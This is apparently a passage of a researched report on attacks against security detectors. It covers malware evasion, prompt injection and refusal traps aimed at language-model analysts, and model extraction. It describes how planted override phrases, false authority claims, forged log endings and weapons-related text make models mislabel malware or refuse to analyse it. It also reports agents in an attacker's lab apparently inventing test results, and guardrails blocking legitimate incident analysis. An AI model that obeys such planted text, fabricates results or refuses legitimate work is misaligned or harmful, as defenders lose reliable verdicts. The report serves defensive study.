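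The CERT Coordination Center expected these changes to stop the published bypass and make similar ones harder to find. It also thought attackers could almost certainly still evade detection by tampering with the remaining features. However, it based this judgment on attacks on image recognition and knew of no public evidence about whether the structure of program files would hinder such attacks.

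### What automated attacks achieve

Early attempts to automate evasion had modest results. *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a program that altered Windows malware and learned from whether a detector flagged the result. With up to ten changes per file, the program got 24% of a general malware sample and 12% of a ransomware sample past the detector. Choosing the changes at random worked almost as well, at 23% and 9%. When the researchers ran ten of the altered files, two no longer worked properly.

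Attacks on research detectors have since become much stronger. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) attacked seven Android detectors using about 225,000 apps from 2021 to 2024. Their attacker first learns on a stand-in detector which pieces of harmless apps to add to a malicious app and when to test the result. It then attacks the target detector, which reveals only whether it flags each version.

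The attack got 78.8% of previously detected malware past the detectors within 20 queries, taking 7.4 queries on average. The rate was 96.6% when the stand-in had the same design and measured the same features as the target, and 73.0% when design, features and training period all differed. An attacker that chose its additions at random still succeeded 59.4% of the time. Much of the attack's success therefore comes from having thousands of pieces of code that are safe to add, and less from choosing well among them.

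These figures apply to detectors that inspect an app without running it. The researchers worked out in advance how each piece of code would change the features, then ran the attacks on the features. They therefore measured evasion more directly than they measured whether the finished apps worked. They also note that the results depend on the code available to the attacker.

Some commercial products have done better. Košťál and Jureček used five automated tools to alter the Windows malware for their poisoning experiments, and kept the most evasive version of each file. Of the files that a 2018 research model had originally detected, 98.4% in one dataset and 92.2% in the other evaded it once altered. The tools had little success against the model's 2025 version. The researchers also submitted altered files to VirusTotal and looked separately at ten products that a testing laboratory had rated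 highly. Most of the ten resisted well, but some did not, and several other products on VirusTotal were highly vulnerable.

Two limitations make it hard to judge the products from these results. Košťál and Jureček did not check whether the altered files still worked, and a broken file that evades detection is no threat. The engines on VirusTotal may also lack protections that paying customers get, such as running suspicious files in the cloud. The results do suggest that success against an old public model is weak evidence of success against a leading product. One tool's developers had reported evasion rates above 92% against two commercial products, so some products may be vulnerable to an attacker who prepares for them specifically.

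### The case that attackers don't need mathematics

Much of this research may describe attacks more sophisticated than criminals need. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved gradients or inputs computed to fool a model. They then studied a security company's phishing detector, which could not classify some 9,000 web pages with confidence in July 2022. The vast majority of these pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. The researchers examined a small number of the others and found tricks known for decades.

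This evidence would miss successful attacks, because they would produce pages that the detector confidently judged harmless, and the 9,000 did not include such pages. On whether real attackers compute gradients, Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they "cannot prove it (yet)".

Their economic argument does not depend on that sample. An attacker will choose the method that works with the fewest resources, but research papers usually count queries to the detector and ignore human effort. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the teams that came first and third relied only on their knowledge of the field and needed 320 and 608 queries. The winning team was the last to submit a solution and the third-placed team was the first, so fewer queries did not mean a faster attack.

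Attackers also have to get past more than one model. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam defences as a series of layers that mix machine learning with other methods. Trial and error is harder because the early layers block attempts to test many messages and attackers do not get the verdict immediately. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) extends the objection to detectors that monitor network traffic. Outsiders usually cannot see inside these detectors or query them, and the paper argues that most defences against gradient attacks use a lot of resources and achieve little.

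*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) questions many supposed real-world cases for a different reason: academics carried out some of them without malice, and it is unclear who else would want to carry them out. That criticism applies only partly to Cylance, because although researchers found the bypass, anyone spreading ransomware would have had an obvious use for it.

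The absence of gradient attacks does not show that detectors are hard to evade if an attacker without gradients can get most malware past a research detector by making random additions. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best one. The difficulty of such an attack depends on how easily the attacker can make many attempts and learn the results, and AI agents could make this easier.

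### The testing lab that Sophos found

In May 2026 the security company Sophos discovered an attacker who was using AI agents in this way. Sophos' *Pointing a Cursor at evading detection* describes the attacker's lab of virtual machines (simulated computers), one protected by Sophos and another by its competitor CrowdStrike. The attacker also tested malware against Microsoft's Windows Defender and kept an unprotected machine for comparison. About a dozen agents in the lab read published security research, extracted techniques from it, tried them and recorded the results. They produced nearly 80 software modules, which tested more than 70 techniques.

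The agents' records showed many failures at first and almost universal success after repeated revisions, but Sophos found that the documented test output did not necessarily support the claimed improvement. Rafe Pilling, the company's director of threat intelligence, told Help Net Security (*Sophos uncovers AI-powered malware lab built for EDR evasion*) that the models had probably invented some of the results, but that Sophos lacked the data to explain the discrepancy fully. Sophos discovered the lab through alerts about files in a test folder, so at least some of the malware was easy to detect.

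Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) also reports that the agents cut weeks of work to days, but gives no timings. Sophos researchers confirmed that the operator later deployed ransomware and stole data, and the chief technology officer's opening letter says the operator used the lab's output to do so. If that is right, the lab contributed to real break-ins, but Sophos' account of the case does not identify a victim whose endpoint protection failed because of it. Sophos sells one of the products under test, so it has an unusually good view of the case but also an interest in how people interpret it.

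The case is consistent with Apruzzese's claim about gradients, since the agents worked by trial and error and drew on published techniques. But it weakens the conclusion that defenders can give evasion a low priority. In Apruzzese's argument, expertise and labour are a large part of what an attacker needs, and here agents supplied some of both. The attacker also did not face the obstacle that protects Facebook's spam filter, because anyone who obtains a copy of an endpoint product can test files on it and see the verdicts.

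It is still unclear how much weaker the objection becomes. Humans reviewed each round of testing in the lab, and agents that wrongly report success can waste an attacker's time. No one has measured whether such labs get more malware past protected computers than skilled people do without AI. A single known lab is also little evidence of how common they are. Sophos could study this one because the attacker left the files on a device Sophos could examine, and it suspects that most AI-assisted attacks leave no such evidence.

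### Training on the attacker's tricks

Adversarial training adds evasive files, labeled as malicious, to a detector's training data. The problem has two levels, as in poisoning, but here the defender anticipates the attacker:

Defender: choose the model f that minimises the average, over training files x, of the attacker's best result

Attacker's best result for x = the largest Error(f, c(x)) over all allowed changes c

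In practice the defender attacks the detector, retrains it on the files that got through, and repeats. Anderson and colleagues did one round of this, with 1,543 evasive ransomware files, and the attack's success rate fell from 12% to 8%. The test used at most 200 files, so the difference was no more than eight. They also did not let the attacker learn again from the retrained detector. They noticed that their editing software left recognisable traces, such as odd section names. A detector trained on these files might learn to spot the software instead of the malware.

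McFadden and colleagues hardened detectors over 15 rounds, training a new attacker in each. They tested the hardened detectors against attackers who could see the detectors' scores. On average, their own attack succeeded 9.9% of the time, and a different attack that they had not used in training succeeded 16.3% of the time. Results varied widely between detectors, and the second attack succeeded 51.2% of the time against one of them.

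This protection depended on the defender knowing what the attacker could do. In another experiment, the researchers hardened the detectors using only half of the available code pieces. An attacker with the same half succeeded 8.7% of the time, but one with the full set succeeded 91.3% of the time. Hardening therefore depends heavily on the "allowed changes" in the formula, because a defender can train only on changes that someone has thought of. Agents that turn new research into working techniques would give attackers more changes to use.

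Hardened detectors also need updates as software changes, and ordinary updates can undo the hardening. McFadden and colleagues compared five ways of maintaining a detector over three years. The table gives the average F1 score, out of 100, and the success rate of an attacker who could see the detector's scores.

| Maintenance | F1 score | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | 99.9% |
| Monthly updates with new apps | 49.8 | 98.2% |
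| Adversarial training at the start | 29.5 | 0.1% |
| Adversarial training, then ordinary monthly updates | 47.9 | 19.4% |
| Adversarial training, then monthly updates that include new evasive files | 49.0 | 0.6% |

The last method kept most of both benefits. But the attacker's very low success rates are optimistic, because the attacker had learned from the original detector and did not adapt to the later ones.

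Hardening initially made the detectors worse at their ordinary work. In the first month, it lowered their average F1 score from 80.4 to 74.8. These scores do not show how much of the loss came from missed malware and how much from false positives. If a detector with these scores caught 80% of malware both before and after hardening, its false alarms would rise from 24 to 42 for every 100 correct ones. The ratio would be worse on an office network, where malware is much rarer than the 10% of apps in the study.

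### Watching what programs do

Endpoint protection can also judge a program by its behaviour while it runs. This defeats disguises like the one used against Cylance, because adding text that a program never uses does not change what it does. The attacker has to change how the program behaves while still achieving its purpose.

*Tarallo* (Digregorio, Maccarrone and colleagues, 2024) showed that malware can evade two research detectors that read the sequence of system functions a program calls. The attack inserts extra calls, calculated from the gradients of the target or of a stand-in model. Malware often behaves differently from one run to the next, so calls calculated for one run may not prevent detection in another. The researchers therefore recorded several runs and planned the extra calls around the longest one or around several together. They then modified the malware and ran it again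 to check whether it evaded detection.

Up to 99% of the modified malware evaded detection when it ran again, and 89% kept its original behaviour. The attack needed only 27 extra calls on average. The researchers describe the tests as preliminary. The tests took place in a sandbox (an isolated computer for running suspicious programs), against detectors that looked only at sequences of calls. A commercial product can combine these sequences with network traffic, memory and the machine's history, and an attacker would have to disguise all of them. However, a behavioural detector can only assess a program after it starts running, when it may already have done some harm.

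Behavioural detection must also handle many harmless events. Sophos describes two weeks of customer data containing 11.8 trillion events. At that volume, one false alarm per billion events would produce 11,800 of them. A series of filters reduced the events to 81,573 serious alerts, or fewer than 50 per organisation. Simple matching rules came early in the series, followed by trained models and steps that merged or suppressed related alerts.

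This is why developers often set thresholds high, as Anderson and colleagues note, which makes evasion easier. In the toy example, lowering the threshold from 4 points to 2 would force the attacker to add eleven harmless features instead of seven, but a program can add the extra four automatically. The lower threshold would also make the legitimate backup tool, which scores 2, set off an alarm for every customer who uses it.

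## Evasion of language-model analysts

To evade a trained detector, malware authors have to change the features it measures without breaking the program. A language model is easier to evade because it also reads text that has no effect when the program runs, such as comments. An attacker can write a sentence in a comment to mislead the model, and the malware still works as before. This mostly removes the constraint that makes ordinary evasion hard.

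This is indirect prompt injection aimed at the verdict. A human analyst who found a note in malware saying that it was harmless would become more suspicious. A model might also become more suspicious, or it might accept the note and report the malware as harmless.

Attackers can put text in logs even more easily than in files. Anyone who sends a request to a company's website chooses the address requested and the browser name sent with it, and anyone who tries to log in chooses the username. The company deliberately logs all of this. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, point out that a single request can therefore carry both an attack and an instruction to overlook it. Despite the paper's title, this is evasion rather than poisoning unless the model stores the text for later use. The same text might also lead to compromise if the model can run commands. A model that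 only writes verdicts can still do harm by giving a wrong verdict or none.

### Three ways to lose a verdict

The simplest approach is persuasion, in which the attacker's text tells the model that malicious material is harmless, or orders it to report so.

Attackers can also make a language model refuse to analyze a file. Companies that offer these models train them not to help with, for example, nuclear or biological weapons, and often add a guardrail, a separate filter that checks the model's inputs and outputs. If an attacker puts a request for weapons advice in the file, the model may decline to continue or the guardrail may cut it off, and the file gets no verdict.

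Flooding targets a model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026) describes a package on npm, a public library of JavaScript code. The package's author repeated a stock phrase tens of thousands of times before the malicious script. Socket, a company that scans such packages, reports that the package also contained injected instructions and comments meant to trigger safety rules. Ordinary software could collapse the repetition before a model reads the file, though varied filler text would be harder to remove.

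If an attacker persuades the model that a malicious file is harmless, its verdict looks like any other. Making the model refuse or flooding it with input leaves no verdict, which the surrounding software can detect if its designers planned for it. A scanner that treats "no answer" as "nothing found" will pass the file.

### Injected logs in the laboratory

Pandey and Bhujang measured how such text affects a model that reads logs. For each test they generated 200 log entries, 120 malicious and 80 harmless. The malicious ones recorded common attacks, such as sending database commands through a web form or trying stolen passwords. The researchers added text to one attacker-controlled field in each malicious entry and gave the entries to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The model had to label each entry, summarise it, or recommend a response. The researchers assumed that the attacker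 had no inside access and knew only that some language model would read the logs.

The researchers tried four kinds of text:

- a direct override, which orders the model to ignore its instructions
- a false claim of authority, such as a note supposedly from the security team approving the entry
- forged structure, which imitates the end of the log followed by a finished verdict
- an override dressed up to look like encoded data

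The study tested four kinds of text in three jobs, with no defence and with each of three defences, making 48 conditions. One defence put a label around every field and told the model that the contents were untrusted data. Another added a filter that replaced suspicious phrases. The last used the labels and restricted the model's output to a few fixed answers.

False claims of authority got 68% of malicious entries labelled harmless when there was no defence. Direct overrides and the fake encoding never got one labelled harmless, even with no defence. Their failure suggests that the model could recognise the malicious entries, so the authority claims probably caused the wrong labels. The comparison is imperfect because an override may itself make an entry look more suspicious.

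Summarising was the task most vulnerable to attack. With no defence, forged structure caused 96% of summaries to leave out the attack, play it down or conclude that no action was needed. A model can fail in more ways when summarising than when labelling, because it has to decide what matters and how strongly to put it. Pandey and Bhujang report that none of these summaries contained an explicit "benign" label, and conclude that a monitor looking for one would miss nearly all the failures. Their own example fits that claim poorly, because the model wrote that the entry "has been classified as benign".

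Averaged over all the texts and jobs, the attacks succeeded 26.6% of the time with no defence and 11.8% with restricted answers, the strongest defence on this measure. But half of the texts hardly ever work, and an informed attacker would not use them. For false authority and forged structure alone, restricted answers reduce the average success rate from about 50% to about 24%, and the phrase filter does about as well. The table shows the success rate of the most successful text in each case.

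| Defence | Labels | Summaries | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 96% | 39% |
| Fields marked as untrusted | 17% | 75% | 37% |
| Marked fields and phrase filter | 22% | 35% | 21% |
| Marked fields and restricted answers | 33% | 38% | 20% |

Each rate has a margin of error of up to nine percentage points, so the small differences mean little. The larger ones show that no defence was best for every job. Marking fields as untrusted cut false labels sharply but barely affected recommendations. Restricting the answers as well made labeling worse, raising the success rate of false authority from 15% with marking alone to 33%. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that a model with fewer answers to choose from is more likely to follow the forged authority, but they did not test this explanation.

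The published rates cover only malicious entries, so they do not show whether any defence made the model flag more harmless ones. Nearly all events in a SOC are harmless, so additional false alarms could matter as much as missed attacks.

Results from one small model may not carry over to others. For example, the study's simulated analyst, calibrated on earlier research, predicted that direct overrides would suppress 92% of malicious entries when there was no defence, but the real rate was zero. Newer models may resist false authority just as GPT-4o mini resisted overrides, or they may be vulnerable to text that the researchers did not try.

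The study also used synthetic logs. Real logging systems truncate long fields and rewrite unusual characters, which could damage an injection or, less probably, help it. An intrusion usually leaves more than one entry. If each of five entries had an independent 68% chance of passing, all five would pass only about 15% of the time. However, the chances are probably not independent, because the same model reads the same kind of text each time. By contrast, if a model summarises many entries together, one forged ending could distort the whole summary. The study scored entries one at a time and did not test agents that search for further evidence.

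### What malware authors have tried

Attackers have been writing messages to language models in their malware since early 2025. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026), written for the security research group Cisco Talos, traces the practice through 84 samples from four malware families, collected between January 2025 and July 2026. The earliest family, FRUITSHELL, is a simple script that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. In a comment at the top, its author falsely told AI systems that the file was harmless and only generated prime numbers.

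Over the next 15 months, Talos found the identical comment in nine other scripts by at least four different actors. Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (2026) adds that Talos traced one text of this kind to an instructor who teaches simulated attacks, and found it in unrelated malware within 12 months of its first confirmed use by attackers. The copying shows that attackers think the text is worth the few seconds it takes to copy. It is much weaker evidence that the text works, because they had no obvious way to check.

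Fetterman reports that the best techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. This is weak evidence of how often an average attempt would succeed against a working SOC. But adding a comment takes almost no effort, so a one-in-three chance would be attractive to attackers if the comment did not also expose the malware.

Early attempts were crude. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes a half-finished program, uploaded anonymously to VirusTotal in June 2025, whose author had included an override and a request for a clean verdict. Check Point tried the sample on OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, and both carried on with the analysis. This agrees with Pandey and Bhujang's finding on overrides.

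A year later, attackers were imitating the software around the model. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes a program that steals passwords and browser data from Apple computers and gives its operator remote control. SentinelLABS attributes the program with high confidence to a cluster of activity aligned with North Korea. The malware contains 38 fake system messages, formatted like the data an automated triage system might pass to its model. They try to persuade the model that credentials have expired, the disk is full, memory is exhausted and operations have repeatedly failed, though none of this is true. The aim is apparently to make the model give up without a verdict, rather than return a false one.

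When SentinelLABS wrote about the Gaslight sample, it was not detected by any VirusTotal antivirus engine that examines files without running them. The sample's fake messages are probably not the reason, because they target language models, which most such engines do not use. SentinelLABS does not report that the messages fooled any product.

ESET researchers found a refusal trap, which the company calls GuardBreaker, in a script used against a target in Ukraine. The attackers, a Russia-aligned group known as UAC-0099, had placed a request for help with a nuclear weapon in a comment. The script was designed to install a program that downloads further malware. Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* reports that the group usually targets transport and energy organisations and has passed access to victims on to Sandworm, a hacking group linked to Russian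 military intelligence. Unlike the anonymous program of 2025, GuardBreaker was used in a real operation, which suggests that an experienced group expected its target's defences to include AI.

BugsToday's *Russian Malware Is Trying to Attack Your AI Security Analyst* (2026) notes that public reports do not name a model or product that GuardBreaker got past. The reports on FRUITSHELL and Gaslight also do not identify a break-in that succeeded because an AI analyst was fooled. Such a case would be hard to spot, since the victim would see only a clean verdict or a scan that ended early. The evidence about named general-purpose models is better because researchers have tested them directly.

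### When the safety rules do the attacker's work

*The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (Cohen, 2026) reports a test of a refusal trap, done for the software company JFrog. The test file came from Shai-Hulud, a worm that spreads through npm packages, and opened with text about classified weapons documents. Cohen gave it to several models in the ways people normally use them. Claude's guardrail blocked the analysis in every mode, including the chatbot and a coding agent. Gemini's blocked it when software sent the file directly to the model, but not in the chatbot. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a locally run copy of Qwen read the whole file and reported both the malicious code and the planted text.

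Cohen watched some of the answers form and saw the blocked models identify the suspicious code, and even the planted text, before the guardrail replaced the unfinished analysis with a refusal. A model that is better at recognising malware would not prevent this, because the guardrail acts on the text regardless of the model's analysis. These results are for particular settings in June 2026, and vendors often adjust their guardrails, but the results show that guardrails can stop widely used models from delivering a verdict on real malware.

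Security work can trigger refusals even when no attacker is trying to cause them. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The company's staff wanted language models to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events, which meant submitting the attacker's commands and code. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that staff tried commercial models first, but the models' guardrails blocked these requests. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. Cisco Talos' *The Safety Penalty* argues that the switch still delayed the response and that most organisations could not have switched so easily.

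The most detailed measurements of deliberate refusal traps come from defenders who used them against attacking agents. Tracebit's *Context Bombs* (2026) describes 152 simulated attacks by agents built on five leading models. Each agent started with low-level access to a cloud account of about 300 resources, which Tracebit had misconfigured to allow ten routes of attack. In some runs, the account also contained a decoy password entry holding a short text designed to trigger a refusal. Agents gained full administrator access in 57% of runs without the decoy and 5% of runs with it. The share of runs in which they completed at least one of the ten routes fell from 91% to 15%.

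How well a trap worked depended on the model. Text on dangerous biology stopped the leading Western models, and the share of runs in which Claude Opus 4.8 gained administrator access fell from 93% to zero. Text on politically sensitive subjects worked better against Chinese models running on Chinese companies' services. Kimi K2.6 was the least affected, though the share of its runs that completed any route still fell from 80% to 22%.

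These numbers may not apply directly to security AI systems. The agents had usually read tens of thousands of tokens, or word fragments, before they reached the decoy, and most strings that caused a refusal in a short prompt failed at that point. Tracebit screened many candidate strings and fully tested only those that passed, so the results show how effective a carefully chosen string can be. A malware author's first guess would probably do worse against an agent deep in a long investigation. In a scanner that reads one short file, however, the string has much less text to compete with.

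The experiment also compared a decoy holding a trap with no decoy at all, so it did not measure what a harmless decoy would have done. *Context bombs* (Cox, 2026) reports that in earlier Tracebit tests, agents did less damage after being warned that they might be facing deception. Some of the improvement could therefore come from agents becoming cautious when they found something strange, though caution alone is unlikely to explain a drop from 93% to zero. Tracebit sells such decoys, so it has an interest in the result. Its tests also left out models whose safety training had been removed.

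Tracebit ran Opus under an exception from Anthropic that permits offensive security work, but text about biology still stopped the model. A SOC that uses a commercial model under a similar exception might avoid the refusals that Hugging Face met yet remain exposed to an attacker who writes about a subject the exception doesn't cover.

### What defenders can do

Marking evidence as untrusted takes little effort and is worth doing. In Pandey and Bhujang's tests, it cut the success rate of false authority claims on labels from 68% to 15%, but forged structure remained almost as effective as before on labels and recommendations. Marking is also unlikely to prevent many refusals, because a guardrail that scans everything entering the model will scan the marked text too. SentinelLABS advises builders of triage systems to be ready to keep hostile content away from the model altogether. For example,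 conventional software could extract a list of the functions a program calls and pass on only that. The model would then be unable to read unfamiliar code and explain its purpose, which is its most useful ability.

Restricting a model's output helps mainly with summaries and recommendations, where free text gives the model many ways to soften a finding. The model still reads the attacker's text before it chooses an answer. Pandey and Bhujang recommend that a model also cite the fields that support any "harmless" verdict, and that software check the evidence before anyone accepts a recommendation to do nothing. They did not test these measures. The citation requirement resembles the stricter standard for closing alerts in Tsegai and colleagues' redesigned triage system. A forged note in a username field would be poor support for closing an alert, provided the software treats that field as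 writable by outsiders.

Cohen's main advice is never to count a refusal as a pass, and to send the refused file to another kind of analysis or to a person. This closes the gap that GuardBreaker was designed to exploit. The extra work this creates depends on how often the model refuses ordinary material. Suppose a scanner reads 10,000 files a day, ten of them contain a refusal trap that works, and the model refuses 1% of the rest. About 110 files a day would then need further review. A second model could easily handle that number, but a small team of analysts could not. Talos therefore recommends that organisations measure their refusal rate before deciding how to respond.

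Attackers could exploit the rule by sending large numbers of harmless files or log entries that cause refusals. ESET warns of a related tactic, in which attackers steer agents towards steps that need human review and take advantage of the delay. Talos describes software that would reduce the delay by detecting each refusal and sending the request to a less restricted model that the organisation controls. The organisation then has two systems to maintain, and they may judge the same file differently. The second model could also be easier to persuade, and an attacker can put a refusal trap for the first model and a false claim of authority for the second in the same file.

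Choosing a more powerful model or setting does not reliably help. Cisco Talos' *Sorry, I can't help with that* summarises a comparison of 66 combinations of models and reasoning settings for security work, in which longer reasoning sometimes led to weaker or blocked answers.

A defender can also use the planted text as evidence of malice. Koi's *Two years, 17K downloads* describes a scanner that flagged a malicious npm package because it contained an unused sentence assuring AI systems that the code was legitimate. The nine scripts that reused FRUITSHELL's comment would be even easier to catch, since a search for the exact words finds all of them. There is also hardly any innocent reason for a browser name in a log to be written as if it came from the security team.

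Fetterman's further claim that the text must always be plaintext, and is therefore always detectable, is too strong. Tracebit reports that its traps still worked about 90% of the time after simple encoding, against models that recognise the encoding and decode it themselves. A search for suspicious sentences would miss these traps unless the scanner decoded the text first. Pandey and Bhujang's failed "encoded" attack does not contradict Tracebit's result, because they only labeled plain text as encoded.

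Readable text can also be hard to classify. Attackers can reword a sentence in many ways, so a list of known phrases will miss new ones. A language model that looks for manipulation has to read the manipulative text. False positives are also a problem, because many legitimate programs now contain instructions for language models, and security tools contain sample attacks for testing. Talos' system for finding AI-related malware treats AI-related text alone as its lowest level of evidence and looks for combinations of signs before drawing stronger conclusions.

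Planted text does not hide the rest of the malware. Cohen lists several signs that exposed the Shai-Hulud file without any language model, including code set to run during installation in a package that should have contained only type definitions. In SC Media's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hades variant affects 23 PyPI package versions*, Socket's researchers say that conventional rules and behavioural checks still worked against a related campaign, and that the planted text mainly threatened systems that consult a language model first. Organisations that have replaced those checks with a model to save time are the most exposed to planted text.

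## Model extraction: copying a detector by questioning it

In model extraction, an attacker queries a model and uses its answers to build a working copy of it or a map of its decisions. The detector keeps working as before, but what the attacker learns can make later evasion easier. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) separates two motives. The first is theft, in which the attacker wants a model without paying to develop it, and this mainly hurts the vendor. The second is reconnaissance, in which the attacker wants a copy to study in private before attacking the original, and this puts the vendor's customers at risk.

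An attacker may be after any of four things, some much harder to get than others. The most ambitious target is the exact parameters, the numbers a model learned in training. For many neural networks, an attacker can't work these out from the model's answers alone, because different parameters can produce identical answers. In a common type of network, for instance, doubling the weights that lead into a neuron and halving those that lead out leaves every answer unchanged. The attacker can at best build a model that behaves the same on every input, which is just as useful for evasion. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) reports copying some networks so closely that the outputs differed by at most 2⁻⁴⁵ on all but about one input in a billion.

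A copy that agrees with the original on most inputs is easier to build than an exact one. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish accuracy, which means giving the right answer, from fidelity, which means giving the original's answer even when it is wrong. An attacker who plans to evade a detector needs fidelity, because the attacker wants to find the detector's mistakes.

A map of the decision boundary near one file shows which changes to that file would flip the verdict. It may not help with other files, but it is enough for an attacker who has one program to disguise. Sometimes an attacker needs even less, as in the Cylance bypass, which relied on a single bias.

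A security AI agent also has hidden instructions, the text its operator gives the language model before any evidence arrives. These might list alerts to close automatically or accounts never to lock, and an intruder who knew the list could exploit it. *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* (2025) treats copying a guardrail's decisions as a related form of extraction. A chatbot's users can ask it for its instructions, but an intruder rarely sees a triage agent's replies and would have to infer its rules from its actions.

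### Counting the queries

Take the toy detector from the discussion of evasion, which gives 3, 2 and 2 points for three suspicious features, subtracts half a point for each harmless one and flags any program with 4 points or more. Suppose it also reports a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(points − 4))

This is a logistic model. With d features, it has d weights w and one constant b, so an attacker has d + 1 unknowns to find. Each exact score gives one linear equation:

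ln(score / (1 − score)) = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b

If the attacker chooses d + 1 queries so that no equation repeats information from the others, the equations have exactly one solution. The toy detector has four features, counting the number of harmless ones as one feature, so five queries are enough. A file with none of the features scores 0.018, which converts to −4. A file that only reads stored passwords scores 0.269, which converts to −1, so that feature must be worth 3 points. Three more queries reveal the other weights. The attacker can then calculate, without more queries, how many harmless features any program needs.

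In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues extracted logistic models this way with an average of 41 queries. The number of queries depends on how many features the model has, so spending more on training data gives the owner no extra protection.

Extraction is harder when the detector returns only "malicious" or "benign". Doubling all the weights and the threshold would leave every verdict unchanged, so the attacker cannot work out the exact numbers from labels. The attacker has to search for pairs of similar files that get different verdicts. For example, malware with all three suspicious features passes with seven harmless additions but not with six. The attacker learns only a little about the weights from this pair, but enough to get that file past the detector.

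The table shows the average results that Tramèr and colleagues report for two kinds of model.

| Target | Answer to each query | Queries | Agreement with target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic model | Exact score | 41 | 100% |
| Logistic model | Label only | 827 | Over 99% |
| Small neural network | Exact score | 5,410 | Over 99.9% |
| Small neural network | Label only | 108,200 | 99.2% |

Hiding the scores increased the number of queries needed for extraction about 20-fold for both. But none of these models detected malware, and the researchers could usually submit any combination of feature values. An attacker targeting a malware detector has to submit whole files and may not know which features it measures. In *Best-Effort Adversarial Approximation of Black-Box Malware Classifiers*, Ali and Eshete (2020) avoided having to guess the features by converting each file's bytes into an image.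 They then retrained a public image-recognition model on the target's verdicts. Their copies agreed with two research detectors on about 90% of files.

### Scores in email headers

Proofpoint sells a product that filters companies' email. In 2019 researchers showed, in a project they called Proof Pudding, that the product wrote spam scores into email headers, the technical lines that most mail programs hide. An outsider could obtain scores because some customers' mail servers returned undeliverable messages with the headers still attached. MITRE's *CVE-2019-20634*, an entry in a public catalogue of software flaws, explains that someone who collected these scores could train a copy of the scoring model and use it to write malicious emails that scored well.

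PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion* names the researchers' firm as Silent Break Security and reports that they used the copy to get past the live system. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) rates the flaw as low severity, at 3.7 out of 10. It says the score the researchers used was an interim value in an engine that detects only spam, and that the vast majority of customers also used a newer engine. The two accounts are compatible, because an interim score can help an attacker if it tends to rise and fall with the final verdict. But Proofpoint gives no figure for how often emails written with the copy's help got past its full product.

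The leak was easy to close. Proofpoint advised customers to reject mail to nonexistent addresses before it could bounce. It said they could also remove the header without making the filter less effective, though some customers used the header to see how the filter had scored their mail.

### Copying antivirus products

*MAB-Malware* (2020) reports that malware disguised to evade one machine-learning detector also evaded another over 80% of the time, but disguises transferred between those detectors and commercial antivirus less than 7% of the time. This gives attackers a reason to copy the particular product they expect to face.

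Rigaki and Garcia (2022), in *Stealing and Evading Malware Classifiers and Antivirus at Low False Positive Conditions*, copied detectors using only the labels they returned. They submitted the files whose labels would be most useful for training the copy. The best copies of antivirus products needed fewer than 4,000 queries to reach 99% agreement with the originals. Rigaki (2025), in *Offensive Applications of Machine Learning in Cybersecurity*, describes the tests on four products, which compared the copies at a false-positive rate of 1%. That limit matters because antivirus products rarely flag harmless files, so a copy that often did would be a poor imitation. Even 1% is still too high for practical use.

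The researchers' malware evaded the real products less often when they disguised it with the help of a copy than when they disguised it by querying the products directly. Rigaki and Garcia still consider copies worthwhile, because direct querying is slow and is easy to detect when the product is online.

*Breaking the Black Box* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 antivirus products, aiming both to copy the detectors and to find the bytes on which their verdicts depended. This team is different from the one that studied selective backdoors in Android detectors. The researchers covered up parts of known malicious files and checked whether the verdict changed. If each answer halves the area left to search, finding one decisive spot in a one-megabyte file takes about 20 queries, because a megabyte is about 2²⁰ bytes. The researchers needed an average of 19.2 queries per spot and 66.5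 per file. For 93% of the files, fewer than 20 spots decided the verdict.

The team then trained a model for each product to predict both the verdict and the important bytes. On new files, these models agreed with the products 97.4% of the time and located 85% of the important spots. Two general methods of disguising malware, guided only by the copy's verdicts, got 9% and 21% of files past the real products. Changing the bytes that the map identified got 84% past them, and 44 of 48 programs altered this way still worked. The map was therefore much more useful for evasion than the copy's verdicts alone, despite their high agreement with the products.

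Agreement rates also need a baseline. In this study, the products' verdicts matched the true labels 91.5% of the time, so an attacker who knew which files were malicious would have agreed with them that often without querying them. The copies agreed more often because they had learned the products' mistakes. One product was right about only 66% of the files, and its copy agreed with it on 98%. However, *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks that exploit model explanations, points out that a copy can agree closely with a model on ordinary inputs but fail to reproduce parts of the model that those inputs never reach.

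The map could also cause false alarms. When Yang and colleagues inserted predicted regions into harmless programs, nine of the 11 products began to flag them, at an average rate of 81%. All these results apply to products that scan a file without running it. Behavioural monitoring or cloud analysis might still catch the disguised malware.

### What moving the model to the cloud changes

Anyone can buy endpoint protection and run it on a computer with no internet connection, where the vendor cannot see the queries. The products that Yang and colleagues tested did not limit the number of queries. The training data included about 100,000 malicious files. At 66.5 queries per file, that comes to about 6.7 million queries per product, which takes a little over two days at the speed the researchers report.

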